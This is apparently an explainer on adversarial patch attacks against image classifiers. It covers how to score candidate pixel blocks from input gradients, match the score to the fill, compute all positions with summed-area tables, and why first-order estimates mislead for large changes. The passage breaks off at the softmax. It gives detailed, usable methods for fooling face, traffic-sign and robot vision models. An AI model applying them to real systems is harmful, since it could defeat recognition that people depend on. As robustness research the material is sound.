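# Choosing where to perturb an image: gradient scores for blocks of pixels and re-ranking by actual loss

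## Background: attacks that change a block of pixels

An adversarial patch attack makes an image classifier err by changing only one block of pixels, a contiguous group that is usually a rectangle. Inside the block, the change can be as large as the image format allows. People will notice it but still recognise the scene. The attack is old by the standards of the field but still works. *STRAP-ViT* (2026) describes patches that fool both convolutional networks and vision transformers, the two main families of image model. How well a patch works depends a good deal on where it sits, so an attacker has to search for the best place.

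### The model, the loss and the attacker

A classifier takes an image x, a grid of pixels with three colour values each on a scale from 0 to 1, and returns a probability p(k | x) for every class k. Its answer is the class with the highest probability. For an image whose true class is y, the cross-entropy loss is

L(x) = −log p(y | x).

A model that gives the true class a probability of 0.99 has a loss of about 0.01; at a probability of 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. Training adjusts the model's weights (its internal parameters) to reduce the loss over many images. An attacker leaves the weights fixed and changes the image to increase the loss. This attack is untargeted because any wrong answer will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks one wrong class in advance and raises its probability.

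The input gradient is the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel value:

g = ∇ₓL(x).

If g is 0.5 at some value, raising that value by 0.01 should raise the loss by about 0.005. For a change δ to the whole image, the first-order estimate of the loss change is Σ gᵢδᵢ, the sum of each entry of δ times the matching entry of g. Computing g takes one forward pass, which runs the model to get its output, and one backward pass, which runs it in reverse to get gradients. These two passes are enough for an image of any size. For a 224 × 224 colour image, they give the derivatives for all 150,528 values.

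Computing g exactly in this way requires access to the model's weights, and an attack by someone with that access is a white-box attack. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines the term as an attack with full knowledge of the system, including its training data. It concedes that this assumption is very strong, but makes it because defenders want to test a system against the worst case. Block attacks need only the weights and gradients, which are the kinds of access that *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (Rao, Stutz and Schiele, 2020) singles out when describing white-box attacks.

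### Small changes to every pixel

Much of the theory was developed for a different attack, which changes every pixel by an amount too small to see. If no value may change by more than ε, the first-order estimate is largest when each value moves the full ε in the direction of its gradient's sign, which gives the image x + ε·sign(g). *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced this one-step attack as the fast gradient sign method and explained its success with a linear model. If the model has n inputs and its weights have average size a, the attack changes the output by ε·a·n. The bound ε does not grow with n, which can reach the hundreds of thousands, so many negligible changes add up to a large one. In the paper's best-known example, changing each value by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record changed the label that the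 classifier GoogLeNet gave a photograph.

Real networks are not linear, and a single step relies on a gradient from a single point. Projected gradient descent (PGD) measures the gradient again as it goes. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack of this kind. It starts from a random image within the limits, computes the gradient there, moves every value by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign, and pulls any value that has strayed outside the limits back to the nearest permitted one. Then it repeats:

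xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α·sign(∇ₓL(xₜ))),

where Π stands for the pulling back. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of test images. The loss levelled off after a small number of steps, and the final losses clustered tightly with no extreme outliers. They allow that some isolated higher peak may exist which gradient methods never reach, but 100,000 restarts did not find one.

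Many small steps suit this problem because every permitted image lies close to the original. The gradient at the original is therefore a reasonable guide at first, and recomputing it at each step corrects the error that builds up along the way. The attacker also doesn't have to choose which pixels to change, because all of them may change and the sign rule changes them all at once.

### Large changes in one block

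A block attack takes away both conveniences. Its usual description has a mask m, an array of the same shape as the image with ones inside the block and zeros outside, and a fill d, the pixel values that the attacker puts inside. The changed image is

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ d,

where ⊙ multiplies arrays entry by entry. Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, an early attack with visible noise, chose this form so that the noise would replace the pixels beneath it instead of adding to them. A value xᵢ inside the block changes by dᵢ − xᵢ, which can be anything from −xᵢ to 1 − xᵢ. A black pixel can turn white. A mid-grey one can move only half the range, in either direction.

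The linear argument allows a rough comparison of the two kinds of attack. In a linear model with weights of equal size, moving all 150,528 values of an image by 1/255 has the same effect as moving 590 values across the whole range from 0 to 1, which is a square of about 14 × 14 pixels. Practical blocks are often much bigger. In face-recognition experiments, *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2019) used a rectangle of 100 × 50 pixels on images of 224 × 224, about a tenth of the area. If the linear model is even roughly right, a block attacker has enough power. But in a real network the weights that matter are spread unevenly over the image, and the block covers only one part of it.

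Formally, the attacker wants the mask and the fill that together give the highest loss:

max over m in M, max over d in [0, 1], of L((1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ d),

where M is the set of permitted positions. The inner problem is one that PGD handles. With the mask fixed, the derivative of the loss with respect to the fill is just the gradient at the changed image multiplied by m, so it vanishes outside the block and is available everywhere inside. Rao and colleagues begin from a random fill, take signed gradient steps, and clip the values to the range from 0 to 1 after each step. These are the steps of PGD with very wide limits.

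The outer problem, choosing the block's position, has no gradient because the row and column of the block's corner are whole numbers. Moving the block one pixel to the right uncovers one column of the original image and covers another, and the formula doesn't define an image between those two positions, so there is no derivative to take. An attacker can avoid this problem by letting the position vary continuously and interpolating between pixels. Li, Han and colleagues (2026) considered optimising position and fill together this way in *InfraQR*, an attack on models that read infrared images. They decided against it, partly because it would add complexity and partly because it would make patch designs harder to compare.

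### Why not optimise a fill everywhere?

The most thorough method would run PGD at every position and keep the best result. Wu and colleagues reject this, saying it "would be quite slow". In their face experiments, a 100 × 50 rectangle fits into a 224 × 224 image at 125 × 175 = 21,875 positions. With 30 PGD steps at each, the low end of what they used, one image requires 656,250 forward passes and as many backward passes. Their training set held 3,178 faces, so attacking each face once would take about 2.1 billion pairs of passes. Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked images, has to repeat the attack every time it goes through the data.

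Karmon and colleagues found that a fill optimised for one image and one position stops working when it is moved. They optimised 42 × 42 squares on 299 × 299 images, allowing up to 10,000 iterations for each, and a shift of a single pixel was enough to bring back the original class with high confidence. Optimising a fill once and then sliding it around the image would need only forward passes after the first position, but a poor result at a new position would be weak evidence against that position, because a different fill might work there.

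An attacker can make a patch that still works when it is moved, but has to train it for that. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) observe in *Adversarial Patch* that a patch meant to work on any image, at any location and on a model the attacker has not seen must be much larger than one made for a single image and location. Because the comparison varies the image, the location and the attacker's access to the model together, it does not show how much of the extra size is needed for the patch to work when moved.

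In practice, attackers first choose the location with a test that needs little computation, then optimise the pattern that fills it. Wu and colleagues do this in their rectangular occlusion attack, and so do Li and colleagues in *InfraQR*. The *InfraQR* attack probes the image with a plain grey square, pasted in turn at 20 candidate spots along the edges (16 distinct ones, because the corners count twice). It keeps the spot where the model's score for the true class falls furthest and then optimises a pattern there. On 300 infrared images, the whole attack cut the accuracy of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, from 98.67% to 0.70%. This result does not show how much the placement contributed, since Li and colleagues gave the patches they compared it with the same locations.

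*InfraPatch* (2026), another attack on infrared images, tests positions by optimising briefly at each one. It draws five random positions, runs 10 steps from a fresh start at each, and continues from the most promising for at most 290 more. The total is at most 340 steps, compared with 1,500 for running all five to the end. Both shortcuts can pick the wrong position. A grey square may do the most harm at a different position from the best possible fill, and ten steps may be too few to tell two positions apart.

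### Where the early attacks put their patches

Most of the first patch attacks did not search for the best position in an image. Brown and colleagues had no use for one, because they wanted a sticker that anyone could print and place in a scene the attacker had never seen. They therefore optimised one patch for its average success over random images, positions, sizes and rotations, then tested each patch size on 400 random images, again at random positions. In their demonstration, a classifier labelled a banana correctly with 97% confidence, but labelled the scene a toaster with 99% confidence once the sticker was on the table.

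Karmon and colleagues placed their single-image noise near the corners, where it was least likely to cover the main object. For a second version, meant to work on other images too, they chose positions at random during optimisation. When they moved this version across test images, the model stopped predicting the original class at 97% of positions on average. Position seems to matter little in that experiment, but the noise had a considerable advantage because it could take values outside the range of any real image.

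In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) already used gradients to help choose where to put stickers on a stop sign, though later accounts sometimes group their attack with the fixed-position ones. They had noticed in experiments that the position of the mask affected the result, so they first optimised a perturbation over the entire sign, with a penalty (the L1 norm) that favours changing few pixels, and checked by eye where the changes were concentrated. They then put the stickers on those regions and optimised again. In the targeted attack with black and white stickers, the classifier gave the attackers' chosen wrong answer in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car.

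Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, later measured how much a patch's position matters. They pasted ready-made patches at every second pixel across 50,000 photographs, which took more than 100 million forward passes. A 50 × 50 patch fooled ResNet-50, a standard classifier, on 39% of images at random positions and on 32% at the best of four preset positions. For 84% of images, however, at least one position worked. When the same patch was shrunk to 25 × 25, the random figure fell to 19%, but 79% of images still had at least one vulnerable position. Part of the gap arises because trying thousands of positions will always find some successes that a single try would miss, though an attacker who can search still benefits. The patches were fixed, so the figures don't show what choosing new pixel values at each position would have achieved.

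*Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026), which attacks models that steer robots from camera images, still draws patch positions uniformly at random during optimisation, because a physical sticker may appear anywhere in view. Later work began to search for the position when the attacker controls it. Rao and colleagues, for instance, let the patch move while they optimise its content.

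In the face example, running the model at every position still takes 21,875 forward passes per image, even with a plain grey probe. Computing the input gradient takes one forward and one backward pass, and gives a value for every pixel at all of those positions. But these values may not be a reliable guide to the effect of such a large change. Mądry and colleagues found that successful perturbations agreed less with the gradient direction as the perturbations grew, and theirs changed each pixel far less than a block attack, which can turn a black pixel white. The question is whether an attacker can use one gradient, taken at the unchanged image, to work out which block to change.

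## How gradients are summed into a score for each block

The first-order estimate for a block is the estimate for the whole image with most of its terms removed. For any change δ, the loss of the changed image is

L(x + δ) = L(x) + Σ gᵢδᵢ + R(δ),

where R(δ) is whatever the gradient at x fails to capture. A block attack leaves every value outside the block as it was, so δᵢ is zero there. If B is the set of values inside the block, the predicted loss change is

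Σ gᵢδᵢ, summed over i in B.

The attacker computes g once, at the unchanged image, and the candidates differ only in which terms go into the sum. For a targeted attack, the attacker instead takes the derivative of the log-probability of the chosen wrong class, and the rest works the same way.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) uses the product gᵢδᵢ in an attack designed to change as few pixels as possible. The attack finds a perturbation that fools the model, freezes the pixel with the smallest gᵢδᵢ at its original value, and repeats until it can no longer find one. Ranking the pixels by δᵢ alone is simpler but left about 1.5 times as many pixels changed. This supports block scores only indirectly, because the attack takes the gradient at the perturbed image and removes pixels one at a time.

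All block scores omit the remainder R. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) derives the omitted terms for the case where a patch is blanked. Even at second order, these include a curvature term for each value in the patch and an interaction term for each pair of values. Li and Yu (2022), in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, can neglect the remainder because their perturbations are too small to see. That argument doesn't apply to block attacks, so a block score predicts what would happen if the model were linear.

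### Matching the score to the fill

The sum depends on δ, which is unknown until the attacker chooses a fill. Before then, the attacker can calculate the largest value the sum could take under the limits on the fill. Different limits lead to different scores.

The simplest case is a fill that already exists, such as a printed sticker or a plain grey square. Then δᵢ = dᵢ − xᵢ, and the block's score is the signed sum

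Σ gᵢ(dᵢ − xᵢ).

Positive and negative terms should cancel here because the attacker can't adjust the fill to avoid the cancellation. For a black fill, d is zero everywhere and the score becomes −Σ gᵢxᵢ. Apart from the sign, this is "gradient × input", which researchers use to explain which parts of an image a model relies on.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, show why the multiplication matters with a linear model that predicts a person's capital in ten years as 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. The second investment has by far the larger derivative, but if the person has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributes $105,000 and the second only $10,000. Similarly, a patch of very sensitive pixels can have little effect if the fill barely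 changes them.

Sometimes the fill must be one flat colour, but the attacker can choose which. For a shade c in one colour channel, the channel's sum is c·Σgᵢ − Σgᵢxᵢ. This is linear in c, so the best shade is 1 if the channel's gradients sum to a positive number and 0 if they sum to a negative one. The predicted best flat fill is therefore always one of eight colours: black, white, red, green, blue, cyan, magenta or yellow. Mid-grey never beats the best of these in the first-order estimate, but it is useful as a probe because the attacker can use the same colour everywhere.

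Now let the attacker choose the change to each value freely, up to ε in either direction. To first order, the best choice is the fast gradient sign step confined to the block. Each term becomes ε|gᵢ|, and the score is

ε Σ |gᵢ|.

The contributions no longer cancel. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) prove the general rule that the largest first-order gain is the size limit times a norm of the gradient, where the kind of limit determines which norm (its "dual"). They stress that this holds only because the attacker fits the noise to the gradient, and that the contributions of random noise would tend to cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues also note that zero-mean noise has an expected dot product of zero with any fixed vector.

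Filling a block with random pixel values is slightly different because it replaces the original pixels. If each value is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, its average is 0.5, so the expected score is Σ gᵢ(0.5 − xᵢ), the same as for a mid-grey square. To first order, then, testing a block with a grey square measures the average effect of random fills, which may be far below the effect of the best one.

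The limit can also apply to the total energy of the change, meaning the sum of its squares. If Σδᵢ² may not exceed ρ², the attacker does best to make larger changes where the gradient is steeper. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality caps the predicted gain at

ρ √(Σ gᵢ²),

and a change proportional to the gradient reaches this cap. Korotkova and Katrutsa (2025), in *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks*, list this solution beside the one for a limit on the total absolute change, Σ|δᵢ|. Under that limit the best linear step spends everything on the single value with the steepest gradient, so a block's score would be the allowance times its largest |gᵢ|. On a ResNet-56, an image classifier, their basic attack of this kind changed fewer than three values per image on average after ten steps. The limit on the fill therefore has a large say in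 which pixels matter, even when the gradient is the same.

### A worked example

For example, two blocks might each contain four greyscale pixels, all mid-grey at 0.5. Block A has gradients (4, −4, 4, −4) and block B has (2, 2, 2, 2).

| Fill or score | Block A | Block B |
|---|---|---|
| White paint: every value rises by 0.5 | 0 | 4 |
| Free noise: each value moves by up to 0.5 either way | 8 | 4 |
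| Total energy of at most 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Mid-grey paint: no value changes | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of squared gradients | 64 | 16 |

Painting block A white has no net effect on the loss, because two of its pixels raise the loss by 2 each and the other two lower it by 2 each. Block B has weaker gradients, but they all have the same sign, so their effects add up and B is the better choice for white paint. With free noise, A is better, because the attacker can raise its first and third pixels and lower its second and fourth so that all four changes increase the loss. The correct ranking therefore depends on the fill, but the sum of squared gradients ranks A first even when the attacker plans to paint the block white.

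Blocks like A are probably common. Ancona and colleagues observe that gradient-based maps of Inception V3, a large image classifier, vary much more from one pixel to the next than maps made by covering parts of the image. Suppose the gradients in a block of 5,000 pixels all had the same size and their signs were independent coin flips. The signed sum would then typically be about a seventieth of the absolute sum, because with random signs it grows only with the square root of the number of pixels. Most of the gradient in such a block would therefore cancel out under a flat fill.

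The signed sum is the correct first-order score for a known fill, but it can be too noisy to rely on heavily. When thousands of terms nearly cancel, the small remainder is sensitive to errors in any of them. Ancona and colleagues also found that, on Inception V3, gradient-based methods were poor at predicting whether a feature's effect was positive or negative.

The row for mid-grey paint shows a different failure. The pixels are already at 0.5, so the fill doesn't change the image and the loss change is exactly zero, but A's sum of squares is still 64. A grey square on a road, a concrete wall or an overcast sky can come close to this case. The signed score is correctly zero because every dᵢ − xᵢ is zero. The grey probe could mislead an attacker in the opposite direction here, because it would show no effect at a position where free noise should add 8.

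### What the sum of squares and the average norm measure

The sum of squares and the average gradient norm both describe how sensitive the block is. Neither formula contains the fill d or the image x, so an attacker can compute both scores before choosing a fill.

The sum of squares measures how strongly random changes to a block would affect the loss, in either direction. If each value in the block moves by an independent random amount with mean zero and variance σ², the predicted loss change has mean zero and variance σ² Σgᵢ². Wu and colleagues rank positions by this sum in their rectangular occlusion attack and call it a sensitivity value. The sum gives the same ranking as the energy-limited score, because taking a square root doesn't change the order of the blocks.

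Real block attacks, though, usually limit the change to each value separately and rarely limit the energy, so the absolute sum is the appropriate score. The two scores agree on A and B because the gradients within each block have equal size. They can disagree when one block concentrates its gradient in a few pixels. Suppose block C has gradients (6, 0, 0, 0). Its sum of squares is 36, compared with 16 for B, but noise of ±0.5 is predicted to raise the loss by 3 in C and by 4 in B. Squaring favours blocks with a few very steep pixels, and an attacker with a separate limit on each value can't put extra change on those pixels.

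For a block of n values, the absolute sum of the gradients ranges from √(Σgᵢ²), when only one gradient is nonzero, to √n times that, when all the gradients have equal magnitude. For 5,000 greyscale pixels, √n is about 71. Real blocks are unlikely to come near either extreme, so the two scores will often rank blocks similarly. The absolute sum is still the better default for an attacker who intends to optimise the fill with PGD, and it takes no more computation.

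*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the average gradient norm to choose parts of a patch, and this score can come closer to that default. Suppose the norm is computed for each pixel as the square root of the sum of its three squared colour derivatives. The average norm times the number of pixels times a distance r is then the predicted gain when every pixel may move a distance r in colour space, each in its own best direction. Because the derivatives are squared only within a pixel, one pixel with a large gradient can't dominate the block as easily as it does in a sum of squares. On a greyscale image, the average norm is the average of |gᵢ|.

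Scores that ignore the fill make most sense before the fill has been chosen. *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None* (2020) compared trained patches placed at the highest and lowest points of a gradient-based saliency map and at random. High-saliency placement gave a slight gain that was not statistically significant. Whether a patch sat in the same type of location as in its training mattered more. This result doesn't test block sums directly, but it fits the idea that a finished patch needs a score that takes its pixels into account.

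### The valid range and the colour channels

The formula ε Σ|gᵢ| assumes that every value has room to move by ε, and a white pixel can't get any brighter. The room at value i is

rᵢ = 1 − xᵢ if gᵢ is positive, and rᵢ = xᵢ if gᵢ is negative.

The corrected score is Σ |gᵢ|·min(ε, rᵢ), or Σ |gᵢ|rᵢ if the fill can take any valid value. For example, if blocks A and B lay on a white part of the image instead of a grey one, noise of up to 0.5 could lower A's second and fourth pixels but not raise the other two, so A's score would fall from 8 to 4. B's score would fall from 4 to 0 because all four of its pixels would need to get brighter.

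Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, derive the same room for attacks with a limit on the total absolute change, which they usually set to 12 for small colour images. If the valid range were ignored, the best linear step would move one value by 12, although the whole range is only 1 unit long. With the range included, the attacker goes through the values in order of gradient size, using up the room at each until the total change reaches the limit. For a random image, this changes more than 24 values on average. Croce and Hein's attacks nearly always did better when they handled the range exactly instead of with the usual approximation.

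Correcting a block score for how far each value can change within its valid range takes one extra multiplication per value. In photographs with blown-out skies and black shadows, the uncorrected score can include changes that no valid image allows. If all parts of an image had equal room to change, the ranking would stay much the same without the correction. An energy limit needs a similar correction. The change stays proportional to the gradient until some values reach the end of their range, and the remaining energy then goes to the other values.

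A colour image has three gradients per pixel, and how to combine them again depends on the fill. If the noise can change red, green and blue independently, the attacker adds up the three absolute values. If it can only make a pixel lighter or darker, the three channels change together, so the attacker adds the gradients first and then takes the absolute value. A pixel with colour gradients (3, −3, 0) contributes 6 in the first calculation and 0 in the second. For a known fill, the attacker sums gᵢ(dᵢ − xᵢ) over all three channels.

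The gradient and the difference dᵢ − xᵢ have to be in matching units too. Many models shift or rescale pixel values before the first layer. The face model of Wu and colleagues works on values from 0 to 255 and subtracts a different average from each channel, so mid-grey, 127.5, becomes a number between about −2 and 34, depending on the channel. The subtraction doesn't change the gradient, and it cancels out of dᵢ − xᵢ as long as it is applied to both d and x. An attacker who wrote zeros into the shifted image to get a black fill would get the average colour instead. If a model also divides each channel by its own constant, the attacker has to divide the gradient by the same constant to convert it to ordinary pixel units, or some channels will count for too much.

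### Scoring every position from one backward pass

Once the channels are combined, each pixel has a single number, such as the sum over its channels of gᵢ², or of gᵢ(0.5 − xᵢ) for a grey fill. A block's score is the sum of these numbers over its rectangle. In the face example, the 100 × 50 block covers 5,000 pixels at each of its 21,875 positions, so summing every rectangle from scratch takes about 109 million additions. Most of these additions are repeated, because neighbouring rectangles overlap almost entirely.

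A summed-area table removes the repetition. Its entry S(r, c) holds the sum of all the numbers above and to the left of row r and column c, including that row and column. Each entry follows from three earlier ones:

S(r, c) = s(r, c) + S(r − 1, c) + S(r, c − 1) − S(r − 1, c − 1),

where s(r, c) is the pixel's own number and entries outside the image count as zero. The last term is there because the two before it both include the region above and to the left. The sum over any rectangle then needs only four entries. For rows r₁ to r₂ and columns c₁ to c₂, it is

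S(r₂, c₂) − S(r₁ − 1, c₂) − S(r₂, c₁ − 1) + S(r₁ − 1, c₁ − 1).

Building the table takes three additions or subtractions for each of the 50,176 pixels, which makes 150,528. Calculating the block sums from it takes three more for each of the 21,875 positions, which makes 65,625. The total is about 216,000, roughly 500 times fewer than summing every block separately would take. Each sum takes three operations whatever the block's size, so the same table also works for 70 × 70 blocks or any other rectangle.

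A box filter gives the same sums for one block size. It slides a window along each row, adding the number that enters and subtracting the one that leaves, then does the same down the columns of the result. For the 100 × 50 block this takes about 150,000 operations. Most deep-learning software provides this filter as average pooling, which returns the window's mean, and multiplying the mean by the number of pixels in the window gives the sum. The table is more convenient for several block sizes, but its entries can be much larger than the sum over a small block. Storing them in double precision keeps the rounding errors small.

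These methods work on any map with one number per pixel. *ControlLoc* (2024) averages a map of sensitive pixels over a patch-sized window, and *IAP* (2025) scores windows with the help of gradients from a class-activation map. But they do require each pixel's number to stay the same wherever the block goes. A flat fill meets this condition and a patterned fill doesn't, since the pattern moves with the block and a given image pixel may end up under a different part of it. The signed score then splits in two:

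Σ gᵢdᵢ − Σ gᵢxᵢ.

The attacker can still get the second sum from the table. Computing the first directly means multiplying the pattern by the gradients at every position, which takes about 328 million multiplications for a 100 × 50 colour block. Convolutional layers perform the same kind of operation, so standard GPU software handles it well.

### Stride and blocks of different sizes

Wu and colleagues move the rectangle in steps, or strides, of 5 pixels on faces and 2 on traffic signs. On the face images, this reduces the number of positions from 21,875 to 25 × 35 = 875. This saves a lot of time if every position needs a forward pass, but little if the attacker only reads sums from a table. An attacker can therefore compute gradient scores for every position even when testing them all with the model would take too long.

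How much a stride can miss depends on the block's size. Moving a 100 × 50 rectangle by 5 pixels replaces 5% or 10% of its area, depending on the direction, so absolute sums at neighbouring grid points will usually be close. On the traffic signs, which are only 32 × 32 pixels, moving a 7 × 7 block by 2 pixels replaces 29% of its area, so the search is much coarser even though the stride is smaller. Signed sums need more care at any stride, because when positive and negative gradients mostly cancel, a few new pixels can change the sum a lot.

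Dividing each block's score by its number of pixels doesn't change the ranking when all blocks are the same size. It also makes little difference for the rectangles that Wu and colleagues used on faces, 100 × 50 and 70 × 70, because their areas differ by only 2%. It matters when the attacker compares blocks of very different sizes. For example, block B has four gradients of 2, and a larger block has sixteen gradients of 1. The larger block has the higher absolute sum (16 against 8), B has the higher average (2 against 1), and both have a sum of squares of 16.

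How to compare blocks of different sizes depends on whether the attacker has to keep the changed area small. If not, and every value has the same limit on its change, the absolute sum is the predicted gain and needs no normalising. Ranking by this sum always favours the largest block allowed, because adding pixels to a block can never reduce its absolute sum. If the changed area does have to stay small, dividing the sum by the block's area gives the predicted gain per pixel, which favours small blocks. With no minimum size, the single steepest pixel has the highest average, so the attacker has to set a minimum or fix the total area in advance.

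To compare blocks of different sizes fairly using the energy-limited score, the energy limit must grow with the block. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that if each value changes by about the same amount, the square root of the total energy grows with the square root of the number of values. The attacker should therefore multiply √(Σgᵢ²) by √n. In the example, this gives 8 for B and 16 for the larger block, the same as the absolute sums. The raw sums of squares would not have shown this difference.

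An attacker may want the score to account for more than size. Kazemi, Kerdreux and Wang (2021), in *Generating Structured Adversarial Attacks Using Frank-Wolfe Method*, divide an image into non-overlapping groups of pixels and give each group a weight. Under their limit, the best linear step puts the whole perturbation into the group with the largest gradient norm divided by its weight. A higher weight also reduces the change permitted in that group. They suggest lower weights for regions where the pixels vary a lot, because people find changes harder to see there. The same division works for rectangular blocks, so an attacker who wants to avoid notice could favour a patch of foliage over a blank wall with a somewhat higher raw score.

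## Why the first-order estimate misleads when the change is large

A block score uses the gradient at the unchanged image, but the gradient changes as the pixels do. Suppose the attacker fades the fill in gradually, so that the image at stage t is x + tδ, with t running from 0 (the original) to 1 (the finished block). The loss then rises at the rate ∇L(x + tδ)·δ, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and summing. Adding up these rates gives the actual loss change exactly:

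L(x + δ) − L(x) = ∫₀¹ ∇L(x + tδ)·δ dt.

The first-order estimate takes the rate at t = 0 and assumes that it holds all the way to t = 1. The remainder R(δ) is the accumulated error of that assumption:

R(δ) = ∫₀¹ [∇L(x + tδ) − ∇L(x)]·δ dt.

Ancona and colleagues write the effect of blanking a single pixel as the pixel's value times the derivative averaged as that pixel fades to zero. Gradient × input replaces this average with the derivative at the original image.

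*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) bounds the error of the first-order estimate for a step along the gradient by integrating the gradient over the step. The error, as a fraction of the predicted change, is at most the largest change in the gradient during the step, relative to its starting size. This guarantee doesn't extend to filling a block with a single colour, because the pixels' contributions to the estimate can nearly cancel and leave a predicted change smaller than the error.

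An attacker could get a better estimate by measuring the gradient at several values of t. But each block has its own path, so a single map would no longer work for all 21,875 positions in the face example. Integrated Gradients, one of the methods that Ancona and colleagues compare, averages the gradient while the whole image fades to a baseline such as black. Its pixel values add up to the exact effect of blanking the whole image, but the values within one block need not add up to the effect of blanking only that block, because the path also changes everything outside it.

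### How the error grows with the block

Where the loss is smooth, the remainder begins with the second-order term

½ Σ Hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ, summed over all pairs i, j in the block,

where Hᵢⱼ is the rate at which the derivative at value i changes as value j moves. If the attacker moves n values by s each, the linear term has n parts and grows at most like n·s. The quadratic term has n² parts and can grow like n²·s² if all the pixels act together. Doubling a block's height and width then multiplies the linear term by up to 4 and the quadratic term by up to 16. If each value interacts with only k others, the quadratic term grows like n·k·s².

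The difference between these two cases matters when comparing a block with an invisible attack. Moving all 150,528 values of an image by 8/255 gives n·s ≈ 4,700, and moving the 15,000 values of a 100 × 50 colour block by half the range gives n·s = 7,500, so the block isn't much harder to predict under the worst-case formula. But n·s² is about 148 for the invisible attack and 3,750 for the block. If pixels interact mainly with their neighbours, which is plausible because neighbours feed the same early filters, the quadratic term is about 25 times larger for the block, while the linear term is 1.6 times larger.

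### A reversal

In another example, blocks A and B each have a fixed fill. As the fills fade in, the loss changes by 10t − 12t² for A and 4t + 3t² for B.

| Stage t | A, first-order | A, actual | B, first-order | B, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.4 | 0.43 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 2.08 | 1.6 | 2.08 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 1.12 | 2.8 | 4.27 |
| 1 | 10 | −2 | 4 | 7 |

At a tenth of the full change (t = 0.1), the estimates are close to the actual changes in loss and correctly rank A above B. At t = 0.4, the two blocks raise the loss equally. At full strength, A lowers the loss by 2, making the model more confident in the true class, while B raises it by 7. The estimates from the gradient at the original image are still 10 for A and 4 for B, which ranks A first.

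A's rate of change starts at 10 and falls steadily to −14, for an average of −2. B's rises from 4 to 10, for an average of 7. An attacker who can adjust the fill would stop fading A in at about t = 0.42, where its effect peaks at 2.08, but B would still be the better choice because its full effect is 7.

### Switching units and hidden object parts

Many image classifiers contain rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Suppose a unit's input is −1 and perturbing a block of pixels will raise it by 5. The unit is off, so it contributes nothing to the gradient, but it switches on a fifth of the way through the change and its output ends at 4. Another unit has an input of 1, which the perturbation will lower by 5. The first-order estimate includes the full fall of 5, although the unit's output can fall only by 1 before it switches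 off. Perturbing a large block may switch many units, some on and others off.

A ReLU network's logits (its class outputs before conversion to probabilities) are exactly linear between the points where a ReLU switches on or off. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) point out in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* that the logits' second derivatives at the image are therefore zero. A second-order correction computed only at the image would miss every switch, so they measure curvature by comparing gradients a small but finite distance apart.

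Switches occur even under very small changes. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its fast-gradient-sign version lie in different linear regions, and that the line between them crosses more regions than a line in a random direction. The line crosses fewer regions in networks trained to resist attacks. The number of crossings doesn't show how much the slope changes at each one, though, so a network could be nearly linear along a line that crosses many regions.

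Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, provide indirect evidence that the kinks matter. They trained ResNet-50 classifiers with a penalty on the size of the input gradient at unmodified images. The network became almost as robust as an adversarially trained one when it used smooth GeLU units, but with ReLUs its accuracy on clean images fell sharply and its robustness barely improved. One possible reading is that a small gradient at the image is a weaker guide to the surrounding region when the slope can jump.

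Pixels also interact because a classifier recognises whole parts of objects. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) gives a toy example in which the score for "study room" is 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book, where each variable is 1 if the object is visible and 0 if not. With all three visible, the derivatives for the desk and the lamp are both 2, so the first-order estimate for hiding both is a fall of 4. The actual fall is 2, because hiding either one removes the whole interaction.

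Redundant evidence produces the opposite error. A face detector might compute its score as 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), where a is 1 if the left eye is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and b is the same for the right eye. When both eyes are visible, hiding one has no effect and both derivatives are zero, but hiding both takes the score from 1 to 0. A block over both eyes would therefore be the best choice on this image, but its gradient score would be zero.

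Deng and colleagues prove that covering a patch captures every interaction that involves at least one pixel in it. Ancona and colleagues slid grey squares of different sizes over a photograph, and only the larger squares produced a map that focused on the main subject. They also blanked the pixels of a handwritten zero one by one, following the order given by each of two maps. At first, blanking did more damage in the order from the map made by testing each pixel alone, but after about 20 pixels the order from the Integrated Gradients map did more. Ancona and colleagues suggest that single pixels in the middle of the digit mattered little on their own and much more together.

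### Saturation and the softmax

The softmax is the last step of a classifier. It converts the logits z into probabilities p, and the loss becomes log Σ exp(zₖ) − z_y. Its gradient is

∇L = Σ pₖ∇zₖ − ∇z_y,

so each class counts in proportion to its present probability.

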